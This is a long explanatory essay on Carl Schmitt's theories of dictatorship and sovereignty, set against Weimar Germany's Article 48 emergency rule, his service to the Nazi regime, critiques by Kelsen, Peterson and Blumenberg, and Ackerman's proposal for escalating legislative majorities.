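# Carl Schmitt on Sovereignty, Dictatorship and the State of Exception

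## What emergency powers did Weimar Germany have, and what did Schmitt do under them?

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German constitutional lawyer and political theorist known for attacking liberalism and parliamentary government and for serving the Nazi regime. His theory of emergency power comes mainly from two short books. *Dictatorship* (1921) distinguishes a dictator who holds power to save a constitution from one who sets out to replace it. *Political Theology* (1922) defines the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a situation so abnormal that, in Schmitt's view, existing legal rules can neither foresee nor govern it. Lawyers and political theorists still argue over both books, and writers on AI governance now cite them.

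Schmitt's readers had lived under emergency rule. Germany had spent the First World War under military emergency law, and Article 48 of the democratic Weimar constitution of August 1919 gave the president emergency powers. Schmitt interpreted that article as a scholar, and in 1932 he defended its use in court.

### The state of siege in Munich

Schmitt began as a criminal lawyer, with a doctorate from Strasbourg in 1910. During the First World War he worked in Munich for the Deputy General Command, the military office that ran the state of siege in Bavaria. Polzin's *The Beginning of the Search for the Eternal Truth of the State* traces his lifelong subject to this job. Under the Prussian siege law of 1851 (Bavaria had its own law from 1912), executive power passed to the military commander, and certain constitutional rights lapsed.

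In a 1916 lecture, Schmitt described the military commander's powers over criminal suspects in a state of siege. The commander could order arrests, searches and seizures without following the code of criminal procedure, but he could not interfere with the independence of the courts, so only a judge could try and sentence suspects. In a more abstract essay of 1917, Schmitt argued that the commander in a state of siege takes over all executive power while someone else still makes the laws. In a dictatorship, he argued, one body both makes and executes the laws, as the Committee of Public Safety did in France in 1793.

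Schmitt was uneasy about the work. In September 1915 he had to write a report giving reasons for keeping the state of siege for some years after the war, and he noted in his diary that he was a coward and gave in.

Schmitt wrote *Dictatorship* in the summer of 1920. Irregular soldiers had attempted a putsch that year, and strikes and uprisings had followed in the Ruhr. Only the president's powers under Article 48 brought the disorder under control, according to the jurist Ulrich K. Preuß in Meierhenrich and Simons's *The Oxford Handbook of Carl Schmitt* (2016). People already called those powers the president's "dictatorship".

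### Article 48, clause by clause

Article 48 has five short paragraphs, which the Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919 Historical* prints in full. The first let the president use armed force to compel a Land (federal state) to comply if it failed in its duties under the constitution or national law.

The paragraph that mattered most comes next. Its trigger is that public safety and peace are "seriously disturbed or threatened". A threat was enough, and the text neither lists qualifying situations nor names anyone other than the president to judge whether one exists. The president could then take "the necessary measures", with the help of the army if need be, and could temporarily suspend seven basic rights. In the translation of the German Historical Institute's *The Constitution of the German Empire of August 11, 1919 (Weimar Constitution)* they are:

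- personal liberty (Article 114)
- the inviolability of the home (115)
- the secrecy of post, telegraph and telephone (117)
- freedom of expression (118)
- peaceful assembly (123)
- association (124)
- private property (153)

Most jurists took this list to mean that the president could set aside those seven articles and nothing else in the constitution. Schmitt argued in 1924 that the president could override other provisions as well. His interpretation rests on the two kinds of dictatorship he described in his 1921 book.

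The third paragraph checked the president's power by requiring him to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, of every measure at once and to revoke any measure if a simple majority demanded it. The fourth let a Land government take similar temporary measures on its own territory when delay was dangerous, though the president or the Reichstag could revoke them. The last left "the details" to a statute, which the Reichstag never passed. That left officials and legal scholars to work out how long "temporarily" could last and whether a "measure" could take the place of a law.

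On paper, a bare majority of deputies could force the repeal of any decree. But Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag, though "only once upon the same ground". An election had to follow within sixty days, and the new chamber had to meet within thirty days of the election. A president facing a repeal vote could therefore dissolve the Reichstag and govern for up to three months with no sitting chamber to demand repeal.

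Article 50 added another safeguard by requiring the chancellor or a minister to countersign every decree, but the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. The Deutsches Historisches Museum describes the president as an "Ersatzkaiser", or substitute emperor, whom the framers deliberately made powerful as a counterweight to parliament. A president with a compliant chancellor and a signed dissolution order could govern alone for a good while.

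### From Ebert to the presidential cabinets

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, used Article 48 heavily. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 1992) counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts, statutes that lend parliament's lawmaking power to the government, from 1919 to 1923. In October 1923 Ebert sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia, where Communists had joined the governments. He also let his chancellor fight inflation by decree, though the article does not mention the economy.

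Ebert generally acted in agreement with the cabinet and parliament, and that difference from what came later matters more than how often he used emergency powers. The historian Stibbe argues that the centrist parties saw the two enabling acts of late 1923 as a temporary dictatorship on parliament's own terms, which would protect the constitution and was preferable to giving the army full powers.

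The last coalition with a parliamentary majority fell in March 1930 over unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. Brüning had no majority, but Hindenburg promised him the use of emergency powers under Article 48. According to the chronology in Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*, the Reichstag rejected Brüning's budget bill on 16 July by 256 votes to 193, and the government put a modified version into force by emergency decree. Two days later the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg immediately dissolved the Reichstag, and the government reissued the decree in altered form.

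After that, the threat of dissolution protected decrees even when no one carried it out. That December the Social Democrats voted against repealing a new batch of austerity decrees because, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*, repeal could have brought another dissolution. They had reason to fear one, since the September election had made the Nazis the second-largest party.

Brüning and his successors, Franz von Papen and Kurt von Schleicher, led what historians call the presidential cabinets. The yearly figures trace the change.

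| Year | Reichstag sitting days | Ordinary statutes | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

By 1932 the president was issuing twelve decrees for every statute the Reichstag passed. Article 48 had become the ordinary way of making law.

### The case for the president

Schmitt, by then a prominent professor, justified the president's use of emergency powers. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), he argued that the president, not a constitutional court, should protect the constitution. In his account, the nineteenth-century parliament could claim to represent society against the monarch's state. Once mass parties took over the state, society's conflicts moved into parliament with them, and the Reichstag became an arena for disciplined party machines with no common will. He argued that the president, elected by the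 whole people, could stand above the parties as a neutral power.

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who had helped create his country's constitutional court, objected in a reply the same year that the official best placed to abuse emergency powers would also judge whether anyone had abused them. Preuß adds the historical objection that the framers meant political unity to come from parliament, president and popular votes working together, while Schmitt promoted the president at the expense of the other two.

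In *Legality and Legitimacy*, which he finished on 10 July 1932, Schmitt argued that citizens obey statutes because they trust the legislature to be just and reasonable. He thought this trust required a people homogeneous enough for the outvoted minority to see the majority's will as ultimately its own. Germany, in his view, lacked that unity, so its laws were just the decisions of whichever majority held power at the time, and each side accused the other of illegality while posing as the constitution's guardian.

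Schmitt then identified three rivals to the Reichstag's lawmaking within the constitution: the chapter on basic rights, the voters' power to initiate legislation, and the president's emergency powers. He put his hopes in the president, since approval by plebiscite was the only justification for power that Germans still accepted.

In 1957 Schmitt described the book as a despairing attempt to save the presidential system, the constitution's last hope. Preuß calls this self-serving. If Schmitt thought the parliamentary system was the defect, a president who used emergency powers would have no normal condition to return to. Schmitt's speech to industrialists in November 1932 supports Preuß's view. He complained of the constitution's "outrageous constructional defects" and hoped the president's dictatorial powers would open the way to reform.

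### Prussia against the Reich

Ten days after Schmitt finished that manuscript, the national government, or Reich, gave him a case. Prussia was by far the largest German state, or Land, and a coalition around the Social Democrats had governed it since 1920. In the state election of April 1932, the Nazis and Communists together won 219 of the 423 seats. The two parties would not work together and no coalition could form, so the old cabinet stayed on as a caretaker. Papen, now chancellor, lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, and street violence rose. On 14 July Hindenburg signed an undated decree under Article 48 and left Papen to choose the date.

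On 20 July, the date he had chosen, Papen dismissed the Prussian ministers, made himself Reich commissioner for Prussia and gave executive power in Berlin and Brandenburg to Schleicher, then defence minister. The Prussian government had some 90,000 police but feared civil war, so it went to court instead of using them to resist.

Schmitt was one of three professors who appeared for the Reich before the State Court in Leipzig in October. He argued that a government of party men could not judge fairly whether the National Socialists were acting legally. He told the court that when centralised parties capture a Land and install their agents in its government, the president must step in to save that Land's independence. Arnold Brecht, for Prussia, replied that the Reich had provoked the disorder by lifting the SA ban and had then cited the disorder as its reason for acting.

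The court found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the paragraph of Article 48 on disobedient Länder did not apply. But it also found that public safety was seriously disturbed, which under the same article allowed the president to temporarily transfer the ministers' powers to a commissioner. The ministers kept only the right to represent Prussia in the Reichstag, in the Reichsrat (the chamber of the Länder) and towards other Länder.

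Papen's government ignored that limited protection and went on replacing Prussian officials and police chiefs. The court could do little once the president had acted. The judges could examine his legal grounds, but when they ruled in October, the commissioner had already been running Prussia for three months. Much of the Prussian police leadership had gone before Hitler came to power.

### Schmitt under Hitler

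Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 27 February fire damaged the Reichstag building, and the next day Hindenburg used Article 48 to issue the Decree for the Protection of People and State, now known as the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended all seven of the listed rights across the whole country "until further notice". The decree of the previous July had suspended them only in Berlin and Brandenburg. The new decree also allowed the Reich government to take over powers of the Länder and extended the death penalty. The police could hold opponents without charge, and within days they had arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats.

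The regime never revoked the decree. Morsey writes that it set up a permanent state of exception, in which the legal order was suspended, and remained the true basic law of the Third Reich. The political scientist Ernst Fraenkel, whom Raithel (2000) quotes, called it the regime's "constitutional charter".

The Enabling Act followed on 23 March. It needed a two-thirds majority, which the arrest and exclusion of Communist deputies helped to secure. In the translation in California State University, Stanislaus' *Nazi Enabling Act*, Article 1 let the government pass laws itself, and Article 2 let those laws depart from the constitution, with exceptions protecting the Reichstag, the Reichsrat and the president's rights. Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, notes that the grant ran for four years. Like the acts of 1923, it transferred parliament's power temporarily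 by parliament's own vote, but this time the government did not intend to give it back.

Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before they took power. He joined the party in May 1933 and rose so quickly that contemporaries came to see him as the regime's "Crown Jurist". In the summer of 1934 Hitler had leaders of the SA and other opponents, including Schleicher, killed without trial. Schmitt defended the killings in an article called "The Führer Protects the Law", arguing that they were an act of justice because Hitler had acted as the nation's supreme judge.

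He also campaigned to purge German legal scholarship of what the regime called Jewish influence. In October 1936 he convened a conference of law professors on the subject and demanded that scholars label Jewish authors as Jewish whenever they cited them. Weeks earlier he had drafted a statement for the Nazi lawyers' league that called for all criminal procedure to follow the principle of the Führer's leadership.

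None of this secured Schmitt's position. By the end of the year, academic rivals who saw him as a careerist convert had driven him from his influential posts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. He turned to international law, at first apparently to justify German expansion. After the war the Allies detained and questioned him but did not try him. He never recanted or held another academic post.

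### Why he joined

Joseph Bendersky and George Schwab, two of Schmitt's more sympathetic interpreters, attribute his support for the Nazis in 1933 to ambition and opportunism and deny that he had any real affinity with their ideas. The timing supports this view, since Schmitt worked for Papen's government in 1932 and sided with the Nazis only after Hitler had taken power. The Nazis who brought him down in 1936 also thought he was a fraud.

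Schmitt's record at other times fits this pattern. The 1915 diary entry shows him already writing what his employer wanted. Polzin calls his nature "amoeba-like" and cites his reversal on the principle that there can be no punishment without a prior law. Schmitt rejected the principle in 1934, but in August 1945 he defended it as a maxim of natural law in a legal opinion for the industrialist Friedrich Flick, who feared prosecution.

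David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman argue that Schmitt's theory had prepared him to support the Nazis. The best evidence on this question is what he wrote when he had little to gain by it. In 1928, in the republic's calmest period, he argued that democracy presupposes a homogeneous people and that Germany would have to integrate its divided masses by other than democratic methods. In Preuß's reading, Schmitt consistently held from 1921 to 1933 that dictatorship with popular backing was better than parliamentary democracy. Schmitt's 1934 praise of the Nazi revolution is much weaker evidence, since an opportunist would have written the same.

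Hostility to parliament did not make a man a Nazi, since Papen shared it and wanted a monarchy. Schmitt's antisemitism, on which the historian Raphael Gross concentrates, is therefore important evidence of conviction. The 1936 conference alone would not settle whether he was sincere, because a convert under suspicion has every reason to exaggerate his zeal. Ambition probably explains when he joined, but it cannot explain why he still called the assimilated Jew the "true enemy" in his private notebooks after 1945, when such views could no longer advance him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the case that he acted from conviction to be strong.

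## How does a commissarial dictatorship differ from a sovereign one?

When Schmitt published *Dictatorship* in 1921, people used the word "dictator" for almost any strong ruler. He found that earlier writers had applied it to Napoleon, Bismarck, Disraeli and even Pope Pius IX. Marxists used the idea more narrowly. Their dictatorship of the proletariat was a transitional regime that would disappear once it had brought about communism. Schmitt thought they were right on an essential point, that a dictatorship is a means to a particular end. In his view, a dictator breaks the law to create conditions in which law can apply, and a ruler who does not aim to make himself unnecessary is just a despot.

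That definition covers both of Schmitt's types. A commissarial dictator defends or restores a constitution, and Schmitt gave him that name because he holds extraordinary power delegated for that limited task. A sovereign dictator replaces the constitution and claims to act in the name of the people. Schmitt drew this distinction from a history that runs from Rome to the French Revolution. Kalpokas warns in a 2014 *Book Review* that Schmitt always chose his examples strategically, though he did not falsify facts, so the history is best read as part of the argument.

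### The Roman dictator

In the Roman Republic a consul appointed the dictator at the Senate's request, usually to fight a war or put down an uprising. His term was six months, and in the early republic he was expected by custom to resign sooner if he finished the job. Until then he had power of life and death. He had no colleague of equal rank who could block him, the tribunes could not veto his orders, and citizens could not appeal to the popular assembly against his sentences.

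Schmitt drew on Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy* to describe the limits of the dictator's power. Machiavelli wrote that a dictator could decide alone and act at once, but could not make new laws or change the constitution. The ordinary magistrates stayed in office and kept watch on him. Machiavelli contrasted the dictator with the Decemvirs, ten men who held unlimited power to make laws and so endangered the republic.

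Sulla and Caesar later took the title of dictator. Sulla held it without a time limit and remade the constitution, and Caesar eventually held it for life. Schmitt saw the difference between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship emerging in these two cases, but for centuries legal theorists treated all Roman dictators as holding the same office.

### Bodin's commissar

The French jurist Jean Bodin defined sovereignty in 1576 as the absolute and perpetual power of a state. By this definition the Roman dictator was not sovereign, however much power he had, because someone else had given it to him for a limited time. Bodin called him a commissar and contrasted commissars with ordinary officers.

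An officer's post is based on a law that fixes its duties, so the holder has some right to it even against the king, and the post continues to exist when he leaves. A commissar's post is based on an order. It ends when he finishes the job or when the person who gave the order withdraws it, and he has no right to keep it.

Bodin put meat inspectors, ambassadors and dictators in the same class. Within that class, Schmitt distinguished what he called the commissar of action, who may disregard legal obstacles because his task demands a result. The dictator is the extreme case. The laws that protect other people's rights stay valid, but the dictator may act against those rights when his task requires it.

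The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius disagreed with Bodin. He argued that a dictator holds supreme power during his term, and that we should judge a legal power by its effects, not its duration. Thomas Hobbes offered a different test in *De Cive* (1642). If the people can assemble during the ruler's term without his permission, he is only their first servant and they can dismiss him early; otherwise, he is a monarch.

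Monarchs found commissars useful because officers with a right to their posts were hard to control. In 1391 Pope Boniface IX, who was short of money, authorised two commissars to sell or lease a monastery's property without consulting the abbot and regardless of the monastery's confirmed privileges. Secular princes later used commissars in the same way against the estates, the privileged orders that shared in government.

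The monarch himself was not a dictator because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he acted on his own authority and people expected him to govern by law in normal times. Similarly, Schmitt called Oliver Cromwell a sovereign because, after dissolving the Long Parliament in 1653, Cromwell claimed his power from God and answered to no one on earth. The major-generals Cromwell sent to tax royalists and disarm his enemies were commissarial dictators.

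### The people as principal

In the French Revolution the people replaced the monarch as the source of authority. Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman and revolutionary pamphleteer, supplied the theory in 1789. He distinguished constituent power, the power to make a constitution, from constituted powers, such as a legislature or a court, which the constitution creates and which cannot change it by themselves. The people hold the constituent power, and no constitution can bind them because they can replace it whenever they like.

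A whole people cannot draft a constitution, though, and its will has no definite content until someone puts it into words. Sieyès therefore held that representatives form the people's will instead of carrying out instructions. For Schmitt, this makes them an odd kind of commissar. They depend completely on the people, who may dismiss them at any time, but they have no instructions from the people that could limit what they do.

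The National Convention met in September 1792, after the fall of the monarchy, to draft a constitution. It finished one on 24 June 1793 and the voters approved it, which should have ended its mandate. But the constitution never came into force. France was at war and facing revolts at home, and on 10 October the Convention declared that the government would remain "revolutionary" until peace.

Neither that constitution nor the Convention's mandate provided for its suspension. In Schmitt's analysis, the Convention could therefore justify itself only by appealing directly to the people's constituent power. It claimed to be removing the obstacles, war and counter-revolution, that prevented the people from exercising that power. Bertrand Barère had already told the Convention in April 1793 that its dictatorship was legitimate because the people were exercising it over themselves.

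The Convention governed through its own commissars. In March 1793 it sent 82 of its members to the provinces to recruit 300,000 soldiers, and at times up to half its members were away on such missions. Even the Committee of Public Safety, which came to dominate the Convention, had only the legal authority the Convention gave it.

### Three questions

Schmitt's commissarial and sovereign dictatorships can be distinguished by where their authority comes from, whether they aim to restore the constitution or replace it, and what ends their power.

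| Case | Source of authority | Aim | What ends the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictator | A consul, at the Senate's request | Restore | Completion of the task, or six months at most |
| National Convention from October 1793 | The people's constituent power | Bring a new constitution into force | Peace, as judged by the Convention |
| Weimar National Assembly, 1919 | The people's constituent power | Replace the imperial constitution | The new constitution's entry into force |
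| President under Article 48 | The constitution in force | Restore public safety and order | The return of order, or a Reichstag vote to revoke his measures |

Schmitt argued that a commissarial dictator can suspend a constitution without making it invalid. He cited Abraham Lincoln's argument that a threatened constitution may have to be suspended for a time to save it. A sovereign dictator, by contrast, treats the whole existing order as the abnormal situation he has to end.

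The Weimar National Assembly shows that a sovereign dictatorship need not be brutal or even undemocratic. Schmitt wrote in a 1926 summary that a national assembly exercises such a dictatorship when the old constitution has gone and the new one is not yet in force (quoted by the translators of his *Dictatorship*, 2014). Germany was in that position from the revolution of November 1918 until August 1919. Voters elected the assembly, but no higher law limited it.

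The Convention is harder to classify because it said it was suspending an approved constitution only until the danger passed, which seems commissarial. Schmitt called it sovereign because no body with authority under a constitution had ordered the suspension. He classified a dictatorship by the source of its authority when that conflicted with its stated aim.

The two kinds of dictatorship can also exist together. In June 1848 France's constituent assembly gave General Cavaignac executive power to crush a workers' uprising in Paris. Schmitt regarded the assembly as the sovereign dictator and the general as its commissar.

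### The 1924 essay on Article 48

The president's position looked less clear in 1921 than it does in the table. Schmitt thought Article 48 contradicted itself, because one sentence let the president take any necessary measures and the next listed seven rights he could suspend. The justice minister, Eugen Schiffer, had conceded in the National Assembly that these measures could include using poison gas against cities. Schmitt found it absurd to tell a president with that much power that he could also ban newspapers.

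In April 1924 Schmitt offered a solution in a lecture to Germany's constitutional lawyers at Jena, which he added to the book's second edition. He held that the president's power was commissarial because it came from the constitution and existed to protect it. A president who could remake the legal order as he pleased would hold constituent power himself, and the constitution would last only as long as he allowed.

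Schmitt rejected the majority view that the list of seven rights limited all the president's measures, arguing that nobody governed that way. Governments had set up special courts under Article 48, although the right to one's lawful judge was not on the list. In the autumn of 1923 a Reich commissioner had dismissed the ministers of Saxony and an army commander had stopped its parliament from meeting, although the federal structure was not on the list either. Schmitt argued that the majority view would make effective emergency action impossible, since even transferring executive power to a general changes the constitution's division of powers.

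Schmitt read the two sentences of Article 48(2) of the Weimar constitution as separate grants of power. On his reading, the first let the president act against any constitutional provision in a particular case while the provision stayed valid. The second let him go further and temporarily suspend seven listed rights. He could suspend only those seven, but the list did not limit the measures he could take under the first sentence.

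Schmitt's appeal to practice is the weaker part of this argument. He showed that jurists could not consistently accept the special courts and keep their reading of the list, but they could have kept that reading and concluded that the courts were illegal.

Schmitt made a better argument in the foreword to the 1928 edition, reprinted in *Die Diktatur* (2023). His critics Hans Nawiasky and Richard Grau called the constitution inviolable. Schmitt replied that they had confused the constitution with each of its 181 articles, giving the sentence that made Germany a republic the same protection as the one that let civil servants see their personnel files. If the president could not breach a minor article to save the republic, he argued, Article 48 would defeat its own purpose.

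Schmitt did keep some limits:

- The public order that the president had to protect included the constitution, so he could not use Article 48 to abolish it.
- He had to leave in place the institutions that the article presupposed, which Schmitt called an "organisational minimum": the presidency, the cabinet and the Reichstag.
- He could take only measures, meaning actions fitted to a particular situation. He could not pass statutes or give court judgments.

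Schmitt also saw a danger in the absence of the statute that was supposed to settle the details of Article 48. Without that statute, the president's power was so broad that in practice it worked as a remnant of the National Assembly's sovereign dictatorship. Schmitt's translators read the essay as a warning that further delay in passing the statute could let a temporary dictatorship become unlimited.

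### Did Schmitt erase his own distinction?

The political theorist John McCormick argues in *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2004) that Schmitt began by separating dictatorship from Caesarism, the rule of one leader who claims popular backing, and ended by merging them. He thinks Schmitt did this cryptically at the end of *Dictatorship*, more directly in *Political Theology* and unequivocally in the later Weimar writings.

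The last pages of the 1921 book partly support him. Schmitt wrote that a law can list a commander's emergency powers in advance only if no group inside the state is strong enough to threaten its unity. He then asked whether the organised working class had already become that strong. If it had, limited, commissarial emergency power was out of date. Kalpokas also finds that the two kinds soon merged into Schmitt's concept of sovereignty, though he does not call this a fault.

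Joseph Bendersky, George Schwab, Ellen Kennedy and others defend Schmitt's Weimar writings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, they read him as analysing the political conditions that a liberal constitution needs in order to work, and they separate that analysis from his later support for the Nazis. The 1924 essay is good evidence for this reading, because in it Schmitt insists that the Reichstag must survive every emergency and that the president cannot make laws. He would have had no reason to insist on these limits if he had wanted a ruler with unchecked power.

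But Schmitt did not hold to those limits. By 1932 he was treating the president as a rival lawmaker and hoping for constitutional reform through emergency powers. By Schmitt's own definition, a president who uses Article 48 this way is no longer a commissarial dictator. McCormick is therefore right about the position Schmitt later took, although the defenders are right about the essay. The distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship remains usable, since Schmitt's later conduct does not make it false.

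### Can anyone apply the test in time?

A more serious problem for the distinction is that a dictator can claim to be restoring a constitution while replacing it. The historian Jan C. Behrends, in an article also titled *Dictatorship*, objects that Schmitt failed to notice that modern dictatorships seek permanent power. Schmitt called rule without an end despotism, but both of his types of dictatorship are supposed to be temporary, so he gave little help with regimes that claim to be temporary but stay in power.

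The source of authority is the easiest thing to check during an emergency, because a decree has to cite some legal basis, but it is a poor guide to what will follow. The Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933 rested on Article 48, and its stated purpose was to defend the state against Communist violence, so it looked commissarial when it was issued. It was to remain in force "until further notice", which was worrying but proved little, since Article 48 set no time limit.

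Hobbes's question works better because observers can answer it while the emergency lasts: can the body with the power to end the dictator's rule still meet and do so? Schmitt's organisational minimum of 1924 leads to much the same check. The check failed in February 1933, when the Reichstag had been dissolved and the police were soon arresting Communist deputies. It would also have failed in July 1930, when Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. But that step was lawful and a new Reichstag met in the autumn, so a failed check is a reason to suspect a sovereign dictatorship but doesn't prove there is one.

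By the time people are certain whether a dictatorship aims to restore the existing order or replace it, it is usually too late for that knowledge to be of use. Behrends quotes the Nazi jurist Ernst Rudolf Huber, who denied that the Führer's state was a dictatorship. Huber argued that a dictatorship is a temporary exception that restores the normal order, whereas the Führer's state was permanent.

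## Why does Schmitt say the sovereign decides on the exception, and does the argument hold?

Schmitt's dictators act on behalf of a constitution or a people. In March 1922 he turned to the authority behind them in a short book that opens with a one-sentence paragraph: "Souverän ist, wer über den Ausnahmezustand entscheidet." The English edition, *Political Theology* (2005), translates this as "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception."

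In German, *entscheiden über* can mean either deciding whether there is an exception or deciding what to do about one. Julien Freund, a French friend of Schmitt's, proposed translating *über* as "during", but the editor of the French edition refused. Schmitt meant both, since two pages later he wrote that the sovereign decides whether there is an extreme emergency and what must be done to end it. In his foreword to the English edition, the political theorist Tracy Strong argues that neither power makes sense without the other. If two different bodies can hold the two powers, Schmitt's definition does not identify a sovereign.

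### From normal life to the sovereign

Schmitt's argument for the definition takes about ten pages. Its steps are:

1. Legal rules apply only in a normal situation. A law on theft assumes working courts and fairly settled habits, and "there exists no norm that is applicable to chaos".
2. Lawmakers cannot describe future emergencies in advance or list the measures that will end them. At most, a constitution can name who may act.
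3. Someone must therefore judge whether the normal situation still exists, and no rule can fully determine that judgement.
4. Whoever makes the judgement without checks can suspend the whole legal order until normality returns.
5. That person or body is the sovereign.

Schmitt defined the state's sovereignty as a monopoly on this final decision, whereas Max Weber had defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate violence. Schmitt thought it mattered who decided because everyone in a political conflict claims to want public order, but a military bureaucracy, a commercial city and a radical party have very different ideas of what order is.

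In Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues' *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (2025), the jurist Anna-Bettina Kaiser traces the argument to a Prussian dispute of 1859 to 1866, when the king wanted a larger army and the liberal lower house refused to pay for it. The budget had to be a law, which needed the agreement of the king and both chambers, and the constitution had no rule for what should happen if they disagreed. Georg Meyer and Gerhard Anschütz concluded in a standard textbook that constitutional law stops at this point. Schmitt thought that jurists were giving up just where their subject became important. Someone still had to decide whether the state would go on raising and spending money, and in his view that decision revealed who was sovereign.

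Schmitt took from Jean Bodin the idea that sovereignty cannot be shared. Bodin held that a prince must keep his promises to the estates except in urgent necessity. If the prince had to ask a senate or the people before breaking a promise, sometimes he would rule and sometimes they would, which Bodin considered absurd.

### The exception and the miracle

The book takes its title from Schmitt's explanation of why jurists had lost interest in the exception. He claimed that all the important concepts in the modern theory of the state are secularised theological concepts that kept their original structure. The omnipotent God, he said, became the omnipotent lawgiver. On this view, an exception in law corresponds to a miracle in theology, because in both cases the highest authority intervenes and breaks the usual laws.

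Schmitt used the comparison to match each period's politics to its picture of the world. In the seventeenth century the monarch stood above the state as God stood above nature, and Descartes wrote that God establishes laws in nature as a king does in his kingdom. Deists then reduced God to the engineer of a machine that ran by itself. They rejected miracles, and liberal constitutionalists likewise rejected any sovereign intervention in valid law. By the nineteenth century democrats identified the rulers with the ruled, and Kelsen later identified the state with the legal order. Neither view left room for a sovereign above the law.

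The theologian Erik Peterson attacked political theology in 1935. He and Schmitt had been close friends at the University of Bonn, and *Political Theology Revisited* suggests that the attack may have surprised Schmitt. Peterson's main example was Eusebius, a fourth-century bishop who presented the emperor Constantine's rule as the earthly counterpart of God's. Peterson argued that the doctrine of the Trinity had destroyed this comparison, since no human ruler can resemble a God who is three persons in one. In his final footnote he named Schmitt and declared any political theology theologically impossible.

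Schmitt replied in 1970 in *Political Theology II* (English translation 2008). He argued that one bishop's case could not discredit every political theology, and that he had written as a jurist about similarities between legal and theological concepts. He also asked who was entitled to draw the line between theology and politics. His defence that he wrote as a jurist is good, because Peterson asked whether Christian doctrine can justify a regime, and Schmitt's comparison of concepts does not require that it can. His question about who draws the line is weaker. He had written in 1933 that any decision about whether something is unpolitical is itself political, and on that principle every objection would count in his favour.

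The historian of ideas Hans Blumenberg made a different objection in 1966. He argued that calling modern ideas "secularised" treats them as stolen church property and so makes the whole modern age look illegitimate. According to *Modern Constitutional Legitimacy and Political Theology* (Gibbs, 2018), Blumenberg proposed to explain modernity by human "self-assertion" instead. Schmitt replied in his 1970 postscript that an age that justifies itself only by its own reason and novelty can claim legality but not legitimacy. He also repeated that he was talking about a structural kinship between concepts.

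Blumenberg replied that analogies "are precisely not transformations" (quoted on the blog Waggish, 2009). He was right, because two concepts can resemble each other without one having developed from the other. The resemblance between exception and miracle therefore cannot show that jurists got the exception from theology. Schmitt could keep the analogy, but he needed separate historical evidence to call the concept "secularised". None of the five steps in his argument about emergencies mentions God, so the objection does not affect that argument.

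### Can the law say who decides?

Another of Schmitt's arguments for the sovereign applies to ordinary law as well as to emergencies. Rules need someone to apply them. A statute may define what makes a contract void, but an official has to find that a particular contract is void, and the idea of a void contract doesn't determine which official. Schmitt borrowed an illustration from Thomas Hobbes, that the saddler's art is subordinate to the rider's, but nobody concludes that each saddler must obey every rider. He also noted that an official's decision can be legally binding even when it is wrong, so its force must come from the authority of whoever made it. This is decisionism, the view that a legal order rests in the end on someone's decision rather than on a rule.

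The obvious objection is that legal systems also contain competence norms, rules that set who may decide a matter and not what the decision must be. The contract statute does not name a court, but another statute does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Schmitt seems to overlook such rules. Kelsen built his theory on chains of authorisation. A judge's power comes from a statute, the statute's authority comes from the constitution, and the constitution's validity rests on a basic norm that jurists presuppose. Kelsen later accepted that rules leave officials some choice, but this did not undermine his theory, because another rule authorises them to choose.

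Schmitt's best reply is to ask what happens when competence norms do not cover a case or people disagree about them, as in Prussia. But naming a sovereign does not settle such a dispute, because the parties can disagree just as easily about who the sovereign is. Broad agreement among judges, ministers and army officers on who may decide what usually prevents these disputes. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart treated this shared practice as the foundation of a legal system, and no single person needs to have decided on it.

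When the Prussian government and the lower house could not agree on a budget, Otto von Bismarck, the king's chief minister, governed without a lawful one for four years. The lower house approved the spending retrospectively in 1866, after Prussia had won a war against Austria, which allowed the two sides to go on governing together without agreeing on who had been right.

Decisionism therefore fails as an account of everyday law. Schmitt can still argue that competence norms, like other rules, work only in normal conditions, but then his case for decisionism depends entirely on his argument about emergencies.

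### Ackerman's rising majorities

Schmitt's definition assumes that whoever declares an emergency also decides what to do in it, but constitutions can separate these powers. The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a way in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. After that, emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them, and each renewal would need a larger majority, up to 80 per cent.

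Suppose a government holds 55 of 100 seats and everyone votes.

| Period | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two months | 51 | None |
| Next two months | 60 | 5 |
| Next two months | 70 | 15 |
| Each further two months | 80 | 25 |

After about six months, any 21 members could end the emergency. The government would have to persuade many of its opponents that the danger was real, and they would have good reason to be sceptical.

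Ackerman's scheme also changes what happens when parliament does nothing. Hindenburg could protect his Article 48 decrees by dissolving the Reichstag, because they stayed in force unless it voted to revoke them. Under Ackerman's scheme, a president who dissolved parliament would soon lose his emergency powers, because nobody could vote to renew them.

Ackerman can accept Schmitt's premise that no law can describe every future emergency, because his scheme relies on votes rather than a description. He rejects the inference that a single unchecked authority must therefore decide. In his system the executive acts, the legislature decides how long it may continue, and neither can suspend the whole legal order.

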